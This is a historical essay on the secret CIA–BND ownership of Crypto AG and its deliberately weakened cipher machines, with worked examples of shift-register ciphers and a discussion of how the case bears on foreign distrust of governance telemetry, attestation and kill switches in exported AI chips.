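# The Crypto AG affair and foreign distrust of monitoring built into exported hardware

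## What the buyer of a cipher machine or an AI chip cannot see

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines, devices that encrypt messages, to governments. From 1970 two intelligence services secretly owned it: the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND). Together with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service, they had most customers' machines built so that their analysts could decipher the messages. More than 120 countries bought the company's equipment, including Iran, India, Pakistan, the Vatican and several Latin American military regimes, but the Soviet Union and China never did. The BND withdrew in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued alone until 2018, when it sold off the company's assets. The full story became public in February 2020, when the Washington Post published *The intelligence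 coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), based on a classified CIA history. German and Swiss broadcasters worked from the same documents.

The Crypto AG case now comes up in arguments about AI hardware. American researchers and lawmakers have proposed AI chips that report their own location or use, and governments that would have to run such chips ask what else might be inside them. Crypto AG is the obvious precedent, but what is hidden from the owner of a cipher machine differs from what is hidden from the owner of an AI chip, and distinguishing the two requires some vocabulary.

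The vendor state is the state whose law and agencies can reach the maker of a product, and the buyer state is the foreign state that uses the product or on whose soil it runs. A buyer state can misidentify the vendor state. Crypto AG's customers thought they were dealing with Switzerland, but the agencies that controlled the company were American and West German. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the GPDel, observed in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) that companies in Switzerland benefit abroad from the country's image of neutrality, which gives foreign intelligence services a reason to use a Swiss company as a front.

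### How a cipher can look random and still be breakable

A cipher algorithm is the rule a machine uses to turn a message (the plaintext) and a secret key into ciphertext, which looks like gibberish to anyone without the key. The customer picks the keys and changes them often. The algorithm comes with the machine, and until the late 1970s the maker nearly always kept it secret.

Electronic cipher machines of that period relied on shift registers, which are rows of cells that each contain a 0 or a 1. At every step the bits move one place to the left, the bit at the end drops out as output, and the machine fills the empty cell by adding the bits from a few chosen positions (with 1 + 1 counting as 0). Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a technical history of the affair, illustrates this with a register of sixteen cells. The key sets the starting contents. The output bits form the keystream,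 which the machine adds to the message one bit at a time. The receiver's machine generates the same keystream from the same key and adds it to the encrypted message to recover the original.

If *p* is a bit of plaintext and *s* the matching bit of keystream, the ciphertext bit is *c* = *p* ⊕ *s*, and adding *s* again restores *p*. It also follows that *s* = *c* ⊕ *p*, so anyone who has intercepted a message and already knows part of its content can work out that part of the keystream. They may then be able to calculate the key and decipher everything else the sender encrypted with it. This is called a known-plaintext attack. The known part can be a standard greeting or the fixed patterns that machines exchange to synchronise. In 1979, according to Crypto Museum, an engineer at Crypto AG discovered that 100 characters were enough to break the company's flagship machines.

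A sixteen-cell register on its own would be easy to break. It has 65,535 possible contents, excluding all zeros, so its output must repeat after at most that many steps, and anyone who knows which positions feed back can work out the rest of the output from sixteen consecutive bits. Designers therefore combine several longer registers through a rule that is not itself a simple sum, and the strength of the cipher depends heavily on that rule. The agencies called a cipher *readable* if they could break it and *secure* if they could not.

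A rigged cipher machine could look the same as a secure one on a customer's test bench. In the mid-1960s, the NSA analyst Peter Jenks saw how to exploit this. His idea, according to the longer version of Miller's report, which ran in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, was a circuit that would appear to produce endless random characters but would repeat itself often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern.

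In *BSEA-1*, the French cryptologist Filiol (2019) has since published a weak cipher of this general kind and explained how to attack it. Its 120-bit key is spread over four registers of 23, 29, 31 and 37 cells. A small table combines the outputs of the three longer registers, and the 23-cell register rewrites the table at every step. In sixteen of the table's 256 possible settings, the output is just a plain sum of the inputs or a constant, even though the constant rewriting looks like extra protection. An attacker who knows this tries every starting position of the short register, about 8.4 million in all. From each guess, the attacker can work out when the weak settings would occur, and most of those moments yield a simple equation about the remaining 97 bits of the key. Ninety-seven such equations are enough to find those bits. The attack needs about 1,800 bits of known plaintext and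 takes a few seconds, whereas trying every key would take 2<sup>120</sup> attempts. Filiol also ran the cipher's output through several standard batteries of randomness tests and found it compliant with FIPS 140-2, an American government standard.

BSEA-1 is a demonstration, and it would probably not fool a specialist who had the algorithm on paper. Filiol expects that weakened designs of this type must mostly stay secret to work. But a customer with a sealed machine and a secret algorithm can run little more than statistical tests, and the machine can pass those even if its designer can decipher every message.

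### A chip in a foreign data centre

A data centre in the buyer state might hold ten thousand AI accelerators, which are processors built for training and running AI models, such as the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) of the American company NVIDIA. The operator owns the building, the power supply and the cables, but it does not write the firmware, the low-level software stored in each chip, which the maker usually signs and updates. Loading only signed firmware helps protect a chip against thieves and intruders, but it also prevents the owner from replacing the maker's code with its own.

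Operators want telemetry from such a hall, meaning measurements that a device takes of itself and sends elsewhere, because one overheated or faulty chip can spoil a job that runs across thousands. NVIDIA's optional service for this, Fleet Intelligence, is a fair guide to what ordinary telemetry includes. It covers power draw, temperature, how busy each chip is, how much memory bandwidth it uses, memory errors, failing links, and an inventory that identifies the chips and their driver and firmware versions. A small program on the host computer collects this data and streams it to NVIDIA's cloud, where the operator views it on a dashboard. The program cannot change the chip's settings, and NVIDIA publishes its source code so that customers can check what it collects.

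Governance telemetry is telemetry meant to show a government or treaty partner where a chip is or how its owner uses it. Technically, it differs little from ordinary telemetry. Tom's Hardware noted that NVIDIA's fleet software can detect a processor's physical location, and PC Guide explained that it does so by measuring the delay in communication between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds has covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip lies within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Real networks add further delays, and PC Guide put the accuracy at about that of looking up an internet address. NVIDIA maintains that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology". That can be true even if the software can locate them, because the estimate comes from software and timing and needs no tracker in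 the chip.

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, firmware or state. In Fleet Intelligence, a program on the host obtains measurements from the running chip. The chip signs them using certificates stored on the device, which trace back to NVIDIA's master credentials. The signed evidence then goes to an NVIDIA server, which compares it with reference values NVIDIA generated when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows only that the chip is running what NVIDIA intended. That is very useful to an operator who fears tampering by a hacker or a dishonest reseller, but it does not address fears about NVIDIA itself or the government that can give it orders.

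A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a device remotely. In August 2025, soon after a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks, the company denied that its GPUs had kill switches (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). Its statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, concerned controls that disable GPUs "without user knowledge and consent". That wording is narrower than the definition above because it leaves out a shut-off that the seller discloses in advance.

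### Leaking, over-reporting and switching off

Complaints about foreign hardware often combine three different worries. One is that a product secretly leaks. Crypto AG's machines did, through a weakened algorithm rather than a hidden transmitter. According to the Daily Herald text, the NSA did not program the devices to reveal their keys, and the agencies still had to intercept the messages by other means. The machines sent out only the ciphertext that their owners meant to send, so a customer who monitored every wire would have found nothing unusual. The weakened algorithm was still a backdoor, if that word means a deliberate, undisclosed feature or weakness that gives someone other than the user access or control.

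A product may instead report data openly but send more than its maker admits. The buyer state knows that data are leaving, but it may not know everything they contain or everything an expert could infer from them. Weeks of steady, heavy load across thousands of linked chips would suggest that someone is training a large model, even if the telemetry contains nothing about models. NVIDIA's open-source program partly addresses this, because an operator can read the code and inspect sample output locally, but it does not cover the firmware underneath. Signed messages raise a subtler problem, because many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, and a chip could choose numbers that encode a few bits of other data. Cryptographers call this a subliminal channel, a way to hide extra information inside a message or signature that looks normal.

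The remaining worry is that someone abroad can switch the product off, and disclosure does little to relieve it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes one such design, called offline licensing. A chip needs an active licence to operate and uses the licence up as it computes. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops. The terms can be public, and the chip need not transmit anything about its owner's work, but the buyer state still depends on someone else for the next licence.

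These worries should be kept separate because a remedy for one can be useless against another or make it worse. Disconnecting the data centre from outside networks would stop its telemetry. It would not have helped an embassy whose cipher machine produced messages that eavesdroppers could read, because the embassy still had to send them. It could also stop a licensed chip from working if new licences have to come from abroad.

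### Design by a rival and approval under a rival's law

In the Crypto AG affair, the rival designed the device, or at least the part that mattered. An AI chip might come from a maker the buyer state has no quarrel with and still need approval under a rival's law. American export licensing already applies, CNAS explains, to AI chips above certain performance levels if they contain American components or if their makers used American tools or software. CNAS proposes that the US Commerce Department define a set of security and governance features and that chips with those features be exempt from new export restrictions. The Chip Security Act takes up the related idea of location checks on exported chips. Under rules like these, officials specify what the chip must be able to do and the makers comply, so no agency has to own a company or secretly add anything to a design.

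Mobile phones offer a precedent for law shaping a cipher in this way. GEA-1, an algorithm that protected mobile data connections from the 1990s, remained secret for decades and nominally offered 64-bit security. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Stennes, Rotella and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker with 65 bits of known keystream could break it in about 2<sup>40</sup> steps, some 17 million times fewer than 2<sup>64</sup>. The weakness came from how the algorithm filled its registers. Two of them, 64 bits in all, could take only 2<sup>40</sup> joint starting values. *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2022), by team member Leurent, described a million trials with set-ups of the same type, in which the lowest number of joint starting values was 2<sup>55</sup>. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists*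 (2021) likened the odds of this happening by chance to winning the German lottery twice in a row.

Yet no hidden owner was involved in weakening GEA-1, an early cellphone encryption algorithm. The design document, which Leurent quotes, required that the algorithm "should be generally exportable" under the restrictions of the time. A spokesperson for the designers later conceded that export rules had limited its strength, but TechSpot's *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design* pointed out that the standard did not mention those rules. The source of the weakness, whether a spy or a regulation, made no difference to a phone user whose data a stranger could decipher.

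A buyer state needs to know what is in a device if a rival designed it. If a rival regulates it, the buyer also needs to know what the regulator asked for, what officials learned about the design while reviewing it, and whether they can demand more later through a firmware update. Approval by a neutral country is little help either, because an export licence certifies that a sale is lawful, not that the device keeps its buyer's secrets. Swissinfo reported that the Swiss authorities concluded Crypto AG broke no law when it applied for licences to export compromised machines.

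The GPDel assumed that Crypto AG never sold weak devices to the Swiss authorities, and thought it important that those authorities could examine the devices and even influence their design. The committee added that this is possible only with suppliers who develop and manufacture in Switzerland, and concluded that the federal government could not responsibly buy encryption from foreign suppliers. Few states could rely only on domestic suppliers for advanced AI accelerators.

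CNAS is more hopeful about good design. It contrasts the Clipper chip, an NSA device with a built-in back door for government officials, with the security module in Apple's iPhones, which protects the owner, and argues that governance features need no secret monitoring. This may well be right as engineering, but a buyer state that cannot look inside a chip cannot tell which kind it has bought. The vendor state also has a reason to keep the chip closed, since it will not trust reports from hardware that the owner can alter. What evidence could make such a device acceptable to a state that assumes hostile intent?

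## 1950 to 1970: from a private understanding to secret ownership

American control of Crypto AG grew out of a friendship and took twenty years to become ownership. Boris Hagelin, the company's founder, was a Swedish engineer born near Baku, in the Russian Empire, who had run a small cipher-machine business in Stockholm since 1925. William Friedman, who worked for the US Army's code-breaking service in the 1930s, also came from the Russian Empire, where his family had fled the pogroms. They met in 1937, when Hagelin was touring the United States with a new machine, and kept in touch for thirty years. Friedman liked Hagelin more than he liked the machines. According to Crypto Museum, they were safe in theory, but a user could set them up in ways that made them easy to break.

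In May 1940, a month after Germany invaded Norway, Hagelin sailed for New York with two dismantled machines in his luggage. The US Army adopted an improved version as the M-209, under a contract worth $8.6 million. It had six wheels rimmed with pins and a revolving cage of 27 bars. For each letter, the active pins engaged some of the bars, and the number engaged determined how far the printing wheel turned. Every pin-wheel then moved one step. German code-breakers could read M-209 traffic in less than four hours if they intercepted two messages in the same key. The Army accepted this because the machine carried battlefield messages that soon lost their value.

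The contract made Hagelin rich, but it also gave American officials leverage over him. In 1947 he sold only 54 machines, while dealers were offering surplus M-209s for as little as $2 each. He complained to his friend Friedman that his business would be ruined. American officials could restrain the surplus sales or let them continue, so Hagelin had good reason to stay on good terms with them over the next decade.

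### The machine that alarmed the code-breakers

In January 1951 the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA), the predecessor of the NSA, received an M-209 that Hagelin had fitted with a new mechanism to make its wheels move irregularly. Previously, every wheel had moved one step per letter, and American methods for breaking Hagelin traffic depended on that regular motion. In the CX-52, the strongest version of the resulting machine, each wheel could advance by a varying amount, from zero to five steps per letter. *The Gentleman's Agreement* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015) quotes a 1954 American technical study, which warned that CX-52 messages would "tax our present facilities severely" and that most of the existing special-purpose equipment would be useless against them.

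The Soviet Union had changed all its cipher systems in 1948, and the United States could not read North Korean traffic during the Korean War. It could still read most other countries' traffic, largely because they used Hagelin equipment. In a report of 22 May 1951, preserved in AFSA's *Hagelin machines, study of* (1951), Friedman called Hagelin's firm the only one in the world that developed, made and commercially sold cipher equipment. The firm was also preparing attachments for one-time tape, a paper tape of random characters that is used once and then destroyed. Nobody can break messages enciphered with such tapes if the tapes are properly made.

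### An offer that officials turned down

Crypto Museum dates Friedman's first proposal to January 1950, when Hagelin came to Washington hoping for a large Army order and learned that there would be none. Under Friedman's terms, Hagelin himself would sell only readable machines, and the CIA would control worldwide sales of the CX line. The Hagelin family would move to the United States. Hagelin would receive $600 a month as a consultant and a payment of $700,000, of which $250,000 would go to his American representative, Stuart Hedden. Hedden, who negotiated the $700,000, became the CIA's Inspector General in 1952.

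Friedman's 1951 report weighed the risks of the deal with Hagelin against its benefits. A rival manufacturer might appear and make the payment worthless, though Friedman thought this unlikely given Hagelin's head start and the small market. Sweden might take over the company, or the Soviet Union might seize it in a war. The arrangement could also cause political trouble if friendly governments learned of it. In its favor, Friedman cited the traffic that the United States would otherwise lose and the intelligence that Hagelin could supply from 25 years of dealings with foreign cipher offices. He added that the promise to restrain surplus M-209 sales required no sacrifice, because it suited American interests anyway. He recommended that AFSA's director describe the deal to the CIA as a worthwhile gamble.

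The committee that oversaw AFSA refused to endorse the proposal. According to AFSA, several members doubted that spending $700,000 was wise, and Crypto Museum adds that they did not trust Hagelin. A revised proposal failed in June 1951. That September, AFSA instead had a secrecy order placed on Hagelin's American patent application for the new mechanism. He had already filed in ten other countries, so there was little left to keep secret, and AFSA withdrew the order six months later.

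Hagelin acted throughout as though the offer had been approved. He sent AFSA details of his customers, and in 1952 he sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine. The CIA history that the Washington Post obtained traces the partnership to a handshake over dinner at Washington's Cosmos Club in 1951. If so, Hagelin was honoring an agreement that the American side had not approved.

### What Switzerland offered

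By then Hagelin was moving his business from Sweden to Switzerland. According to the Swiss National Museum's *The CX-52 cipher machine and an espionage scandal* (2020), Sweden regarded cipher machines as armaments and restricted their export. Swedish intelligence had also refused to approve his proposed sales to Indonesia, Turkey and Egypt, and he resented Swedish taxes. He had bought a villa in Zug in 1948, and Crypto AG opened there in 1952 with two employees. Production stayed in Stockholm for several more years.

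When Friedman asked in 1955 why the family had not moved the business to the United States instead, Hagelin replied that American law could and would restrict his exports. Swiss rules were lighter, but his private promise to the Americans still limited his sales, much as the Swedish controls he had escaped had done. Because this limit was less visible, a government that bought a second-rate machine in Zug had no reason to look for another supplier, as it could have done if Sweden had refused the sale.

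The Swiss address probably also helped sales. In *Report of Visit to Crypto A.G. (Hagelin)*, Friedman (1955) noted the Hagelins' complaint that national pride made some countries reluctant to accept foreign machines. Switzerland's neutral image may have reduced that reluctance, although Hagelin seems to have moved there for business reasons.

### An understanding kept off paper

Negotiations resumed in 1953 after GCHQ, the British code-breaking agency, pressed for action on Hagelin. On 5 December, Hagelin and Friedman met General Ralph Canine, the NSA's first director. They agreed that the NSA would give Hagelin a list of countries to which he must not sell CX or one-time-tape machines, and would compensate him for lost sales. He would report on his customers and future designs, and the United States would have first refusal if he sold the company. Hagelin suggested that the NSA could design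 the cryptographic core of the CX-52.

Two days later the United States Communications Intelligence Board, the body that coordinated American code-breaking, rejected the deal. One objection was that a list of forbidden customers would show Hagelin whose messages the NSA wanted to read. The two sides settled for a six-month "gentlemen's understanding", which Hagelin kept observing long after it lapsed in July 1954.

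Friedman travelled to Zug in February 1955 with a new offer and stayed at Hagelin's house. He had expected Hagelin to take time over it, but Hagelin accepted at once and asked that nothing be put in writing. The NSA has blacked out the terms in Friedman's report, but Reuvers and Simons have reconstructed them with the help of the later leak. Hagelin would keep secure machines from proscribed countries without payment, and the NSA would write the CX-52's manuals and tell NATO that the machine was good if properly used. American officials had also found a job for his wife's cousin and helped his son-in-law stay on active duty in the US Air Force.

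The same report shows how customers were sorted in practice. Belgium had ordered more than 200 machines of the strongest CX-52 type. India saw only the C-52, a simpler model whose wheels moved regularly. Friedman asked whether the Egyptians had made trouble about not getting the better machine. "We just stopped talking about the CX", Hagelin answered, and the Egyptians were satisfied with the C-52. Friedman also proposed treating Yugoslavia as a Soviet satellite for the time being, and Hagelin agreed immediately.

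But the Americans failed to keep their side of the bargain. Friedman had a heart attack soon after returning from Zug, the NSA refused to recommend the CX-52 to NATO, and its code-breakers again objected to handing over the list. Unsold CX machines piled up in Hagelin's warehouse, and he began quietly selling them to countries that were supposed to be denied them. By late 1957 he had sold 347 in Asia and the Middle East. In the mid-1950s the NSA had less control over sales than Kornbluh (2020) describes in *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years*, which says the handshake deal allowed the agency to dictate where breakable and unbreakable machines went.

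Surplus M-209s also kept getting out of US control. In a memorandum to the NSA's director, Friedman (1958) reported that he had just assured Hagelin he no longer needed to worry about them when Hagelin wrote that a US Navy office had offered twenty to Argentina. Friedman wondered how much his assurance would now be worth.

### Three grades of machine

On another visit to Zug, in September 1957, Friedman learned that Crypto AG now made each machine in three grades, which Hagelin had not mentioned before. NATO members and other Western-oriented countries would get the best, with one-time tape where appropriate, shielding against stray radio emissions and full instructions for proper use. Friendly neutral countries would get a less flexible version. Countries that leaned towards the Soviet Union, or whose loyalties seemed doubtful, would get a simpler mechanism and no option to use one-time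 tape. This group included India, Indonesia, Egypt and the rest of the Middle East. Reuvers and Simons list Switzerland itself among the countries suggested for the middle grade.

Each grade had its own brochures and manuals, with "secret marks" so that the company could tell them apart. The pocket-sized CD-55 was available to everyone and worked much like the old M-209, so the NSA could break it. The CD-57, which had the new irregular mechanism, was for NATO and its friends. The two machines looked alike except for the colour of the case, so customers could not easily tell them apart.

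A manual could weaken a machine without any change to its parts. The operator set the pins on the wheels and the lugs on the bars, and poor settings made the cipher repeat sooner, so an operator who followed bad advice would produce messages that were easier to break. The National Security Archive (2020), a Washington research centre that published many of Friedman's papers, thinks the documents support this explanation but says the exact method used on the CX-52 is unknown. It is also uncertain how much of the advice came from the NSA at this stage. Friedman was preparing a CX-52 booklet in 1955, but Hagelin said in 1957 that he had written the graded manuals himself because the NSA had not helped.

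### SPARTAN

Hagelin was 65 and tired of the arrangement. His competitor Siemens, the West German electronics company, was free to sell one-time-tape equipment to every country outside the Soviet bloc, while he was turning customers away. He told Friedman he was considering selling his company to Siemens or merging with it, and that Siemens could then deal with the restrictions. Friedman reminded him that he could also sell to the Americans.

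The NSA's leadership opposed a purchase, partly because its analysts expected to break at least some CX-52 traffic anyway. In May 1958 the agency handed the files to the CIA, whose negotiator soon worked out a covert purchase for $2 million, with a German entrepreneur as the apparent owner. Accountants then concluded that the company was worth less than that, and the NSA, evenly split on the merits of the purchase, withdrew its support in October 1959.

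Hagelin and the CIA signed a licensing agreement, code-named SPARTAN, on 10 November 1960, putting their old understanding into writing. Hagelin kept the company and could sell anything to NATO countries, Switzerland and Sweden. An attached chart set out what he could sell to everyone else. Crypto Museum gives the payments as $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year for consultancy, for at least five years. The Washington Post's account, as printed by the Daily Herald, reports $855,000, a retainer of $70,000 a year and $10,000 payments for marketing. Since Crypto Museum dates the marketing money to a revision in 1963, the newspaper's total may include later compensation.

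Sales to Latin America show how much tighter control became. In the 1950s the NSA would not admit its interest in the region, so Hagelin sold there freely. After the NSA told him of its interest in 1960, he stopped supplying secure machines there, stopped advertising the CX-52 south of the Mexican border, and persuaded Brazil to replace its one-time-tape machines with a model whose messages analysts could read. By 1969, according to Crypto Museum, only Argentina was still using a machine that the analysts could not attack, though the museum has also found one-time-tape machines from Uruguay.

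The 1963 revision tightened the sales rules at the NSA's request, and the CIA paid Hagelin more for the business he would lose. The CIA also agreed to pay him $10,000 a year for sales efforts in countries that might be unprofitable but where the NSA wanted exploitable machines in use. This went beyond the original aim of keeping secure machines from certain buyers. The two agencies also undertook to rewrite the instruction manuals to give different customers different ideas of what secure operation meant.

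### From withholding to weakening

The CIA called the earlier arrangement a "denial operation", an effort to keep useful technology from an opponent. Its weakness was that a country denied a good machine might find one elsewhere. American officials had long wondered whether Hagelin would let them tamper with his designs, but Friedman had stopped them from asking because he thought the request would go too far. Hagelin suggested in 1953 that the NSA design the core of the CX-52, so Friedman may have underestimated his willingness to cooperate.

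The CX-52M of 1965 was the first clear case of the NSA redesigning a product to make its buyers' messages easier to read. In some settings, the ordinary CX-52's sequence repeated after a short time, which made messages easy to break. Peter Jenks, the NSA analyst behind the rigged electronic circuits, lengthened the cycle but made the wheels move in a pattern that looked irregular and that he knew how to predict. Hagelin knew this but said nothing while Crypto AG advertised the machine as a more secure variant and customers ordered it in quantity.

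A customer who had worried about short cycles could have checked the new model and found the problem solved. That made the CX-52M much more effective at attracting targets than a plainly inferior machine. The agencies could also decide which buyers received it, so they needed no country list to limit the damage to American interests. The same idea carried over to electronic machines, whose algorithms Crypto AG lacked the experience to design itself. By 1967, Crypto Museum writes, SPARTAN had exceeded every expectation at the CIA and the NSA. The CIA history describes the change as a move from denial to "active measures".

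### The purchase of June 1970

All of this still depended on Hagelin, who was in his seventies. His wife died in November 1966, and the CIA feared that he would retire. In January 1967 an officer of the French cipher bureau offered to buy the company on behalf of the French and West German governments. Hagelin told his CIA contact about the offer, but the Americans did not decide what to do for more than two years. In early 1969 Wilhelm Göing, a senior official of the West German cipher service, came to Washington to ask whether the Americans wanted to join as partners. The NSA at first saw only a technical role for itself.

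By the autumn the agencies had agreed to an equal partnership with the BND, on condition that France was left out. The NSA had not wanted French involvement, and in the 1950s it had blamed poor French cipher practice for leaks of NATO secrets to Moscow. Siemens was originally going to provide West Germany's half of the money and become a genuine co-owner, but it backed out in December 1969, and the chancellor's intelligence coordinator found the money instead.

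Hagelin sold the company on 4 June 1970 for 25 million Swiss francs, payable in three instalments. Crypto Museum converts this to about $7 million, while the Daily Herald text gives $5.75 million. The lower figure better matches the exchange rate of the time, roughly 4.3 francs to the dollar. On 12 June a memorandum between the services gave the CIA half the shares. They named the operation Thesaurus, later Rubicon, and called the company Minerva.

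To hide the new owners, the BND adapted a structure that Hagelin had set up around 1950 to reduce his taxes. Crypto AG belonged to a holding company in Liechtenstein. On paper, that holding company belonged to Anstalt Domar, an entity created by the Liechtenstein law firm Marxer and Goop. A signed transfer form with the new owner's name left blank gave the real ownership to whoever held the form. The shares were bearer shares, which also belong to whoever holds them and don't require the owner's name in a register.

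In 1970 the purchase money went from West Germany's federal property administration, which the BND often used for secret transactions, to a trust company in Munich, the Deutsche Treuhand-Gesellschaft. The trust company bought out Hagelin's foundation and received a new blank form from Domar. It passed the form to the property administration, which gave it to the BND. Crypto Museum's account shows how little each party could see:

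| Party | Apparent owner of Crypto AG |
|---|---|
| The public | Anstalt Domar |
| Marxer and Goop | The Munich trust company |
| The Munich trust company | The federal property administration |
| French and Swedish intelligence, as the partners intended | Siemens |

According to the BND's own history, the law firm received its annual salary "less for the extensive work but more for their silence and acceptance", so the lawyers must have realised that somebody valued discretion. But they could not have named the BND, and the trust company could not have named the CIA.

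Siemens could claim to own Crypto AG if anyone questioned the ownership. According to the Daily Herald text, it supplied an advisory board that helped Crypto AG with new products in return for five per cent of sales. The BND could influence designs through this board, and the visible cooperation would make Siemens's claim believable. The partners did not inform the Swiss government, so that it could plausibly deny knowledge, but they assumed that Hagelin would tell it.

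Sture Nyberg, who had run the business day to day for a decade and now became chief executive, was the only member of the new board who knew about the CIA's involvement. Hagelin's son Bo, once his intended successor, knew nothing of the sale. The CIA worried that he would try to stop it or expose the buyers, but he died in a car crash that November. In August 1970 NSA representatives visited the factory and saw a problem: Crypto AG's engineers were improving and modifying machines for almost any customer who asked, and most of them had no idea that their new owners wanted the ciphers to stay weak.

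## 1970 to 1992: how the machines were weakened and what customers noticed

The CIA and the BND now owned Crypto AG, but its engineers were trying to build good cipher machines. Telling them the truth would have spread the secret through the factory, so the agencies arranged for weak algorithms to come from outside, presented as expert advice.

The West German cipher service, the Zentralstelle für das Chiffrierwesen (ZfCh), gave its input to Siemens, which passed it on through the advisory board it provided to Crypto AG. The Americans used a cover firm called Intercom Associates, staffed by people from the CIA and the NSA. Some of its supposed consultants, including Nora Mackebee of the NSA, advised the developers in Zug in person. Intercom also passed NSA algorithms to the American electronics company Motorola, which built them into products for Crypto AG. According to the Daily Herald text,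 executives often let employees believe that the outside designs were part of the consulting arrangement with Siemens.

Motorola became involved because Crypto AG's engineers had been working on a new electronic machine since 1970 and still had nothing to sell in 1973. The NSA thought it could design one in six months, which proved too optimistic. In mid-1974 Intercom approached Motorola's chief executive, Bob Galvin. He learned that the CIA and the NSA were supplying the designs, but Crypto Museum writes that they let him think Siemens owned Crypto AG. Motorola's engineers in Phoenix wrote the NSA's algorithm as software for a microprocessor, and the first thirty HC-570 desktop machines went on the market in early 1977. Siemens developed a portable version, the HC-520, in Munich. Because the algorithm was software, the agencies could change it by replacing a few memory chips.

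Crypto AG's first electronic machine, the H-460, had taken even longer. The NSA delivered an algorithm for it in March 1965, but the company had almost no experience with electronics. The Italian Army ordered 280 machines and sent back the first 82, which failed when shaken or when the temperature changed. ZfCh brought in Siemens to redesign the machine, and it went back on sale in 1972. It was the company's main electronic product, and West Germany now owned half the company. But that November the NSA's Frank Raven refused to tell ZfCh how to break the machine, because the algorithm predated the joint purchase. He relented the following spring, on condition that nobody wrote anything down.

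### A fifteen-bit example

The H-460's algorithm used shift registers, the rows of cells that produce a keystream. A register with only four cells is enough to show how its output can look random and still be predictable. Suppose each new bit is the sum of the two oldest bits in the register:

*s*(*n*+4) = *s*(*n*+1) + *s*(*n*) (mod 2)

"Mod 2" means that 1 + 1 counts as 0. If the key sets the cells to 1000, the first five steps are:

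| Step | Cells | Bit sent out | New bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 2 | 0001 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 3 | 0010 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 4 | 0100 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 5 | 1001 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

Continuing in the same way gives 100010011010111. After these 15 bits the cells are back at 1000 and the sequence repeats. Fifteen is the longest possible cycle, because four cells can hold only 15 patterns other than 0000, which would produce only zeros.

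Simple tests would find little wrong with this sequence. It has 8 ones and 7 zeros, as even a split as 15 bits allows. Going once round the cycle, the pairs 01, 10 and 11 each occur four times and 00 occurs three times. But an eavesdropper who obtains eight consecutive bits can work out the rule. Let the unknown rule be

*s*(*n*+4) = *a*·*s*(*n*) + *b*·*s*(*n*+1) + *c*·*s*(*n*+2) + *d*·*s*(*n*+3),

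where each of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* is 0 or 1. The first eight bits are 10001001. The group 1000 led to a 1, so *a* = 1. The group 0001 led to a 0, so *d* = 0. In the same way 0010 gives *c* = 0 and 0100 gives *b* = 1. That is the original rule, and every later bit follows from it.

Making a single register longer does not help much. A register of 31 cells can run for more than two billion steps before it repeats, but 62 consecutive bits of its output are enough to find its rule. A known-plaintext attack can supply those bits. In the five-bit code that teleprinters used, thirteen correctly guessed letters would give 65 bits.

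The real algorithms were far more complex. They combined registers in ways that could not be reduced to four easy equations, and breaking them took a lot of computing power. The user of an H-460 set a basic key of 25 letters, which allows about 2<sup>117</sup> combinations, too many to try. Only someone who knew the design's weaknesses could avoid most of that work. According to Crypto Museum's *Exploitable weaknesses in a cipher system*, the NSA often weakened an algorithm just enough for its own supercomputers to break it, on the assumption that nobody else had such machines. This was unsafe, because even an allied agency without one could get comparable results. ZfCh had no Cray supercomputer until 1985, but its programmers did so with a method they called hypothesis-tracking.

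### An NSA cipher that an outsider has broken

The H-460's algorithm remains hard to study. Crypto Museum has a later version of the machine, but in *H-460* it still appeals for a detailed description of the algorithm. The PX-1000, a Dutch product, is a better public example of the NSA's methods.

The PX-1000 was a pocket-sized message terminal from Text Lite, a small Amsterdam company, and Philips began selling it in 1983. It encrypted text with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published American cipher that was considered strong at the time. The NSA objected to the sale of DES in a cheap consumer product. Philips sold the entire stock of 12,000 units to the Americans for 16.6 million guilders, according to Crypto Museum's *PX-1000Cr algorithm*, and replaced DES with an algorithm from the NSA. The new version, the PX-1000Cr, had a 64-bit key instead of the 56-bit key used by DES, so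 a buyer comparing the two specifications would have seen the change as an improvement.

The new algorithm combined four shift registers of 27, 29, 31 and 32 cells. Eight nonlinear tables then turned groups of six bits into single bits, and the previous four characters of ciphertext fed back into the calculation. These are sensible ways to strengthen a cipher, but the key setup undid much of the benefit. The user typed sixteen characters, and the device kept four bits of each. It then filled most of the register storage with those bits and their opposites, so half of the starting contents could be deduced from the other half.

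The message format leaked further information. The device stored each character in eight bits but used only seven for text, so the eighth bit was nearly always 0 and exposed one bit of keystream per character. The first character of every message was also fixed.

Since the firmware had no protection, the museum could copy it from the chips and publish it. In *NSA’s Backdoor of the PX1000-Cr* (2022), Marsiske explained how to break the cipher. He rewrote its tables as equations and used analysis software to trace how each register bit depended on earlier ones. He then gave the results to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of equations. It recovered the key and the message from 17 characters of ciphertext in less than four seconds on a laptop. The attack requires no prior knowledge of the text. Crypto Museum's *NSA algorithm broken by Stef* (2022) says that the same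 method does not work against DES and that the NSA's own method from the 1980s is still unknown.

The museum's analysts also concluded that only 32 of the 64 key bits matter. If searching all 64-bit keys took a year, searching all 32-bit keys would take about 0.007 seconds.

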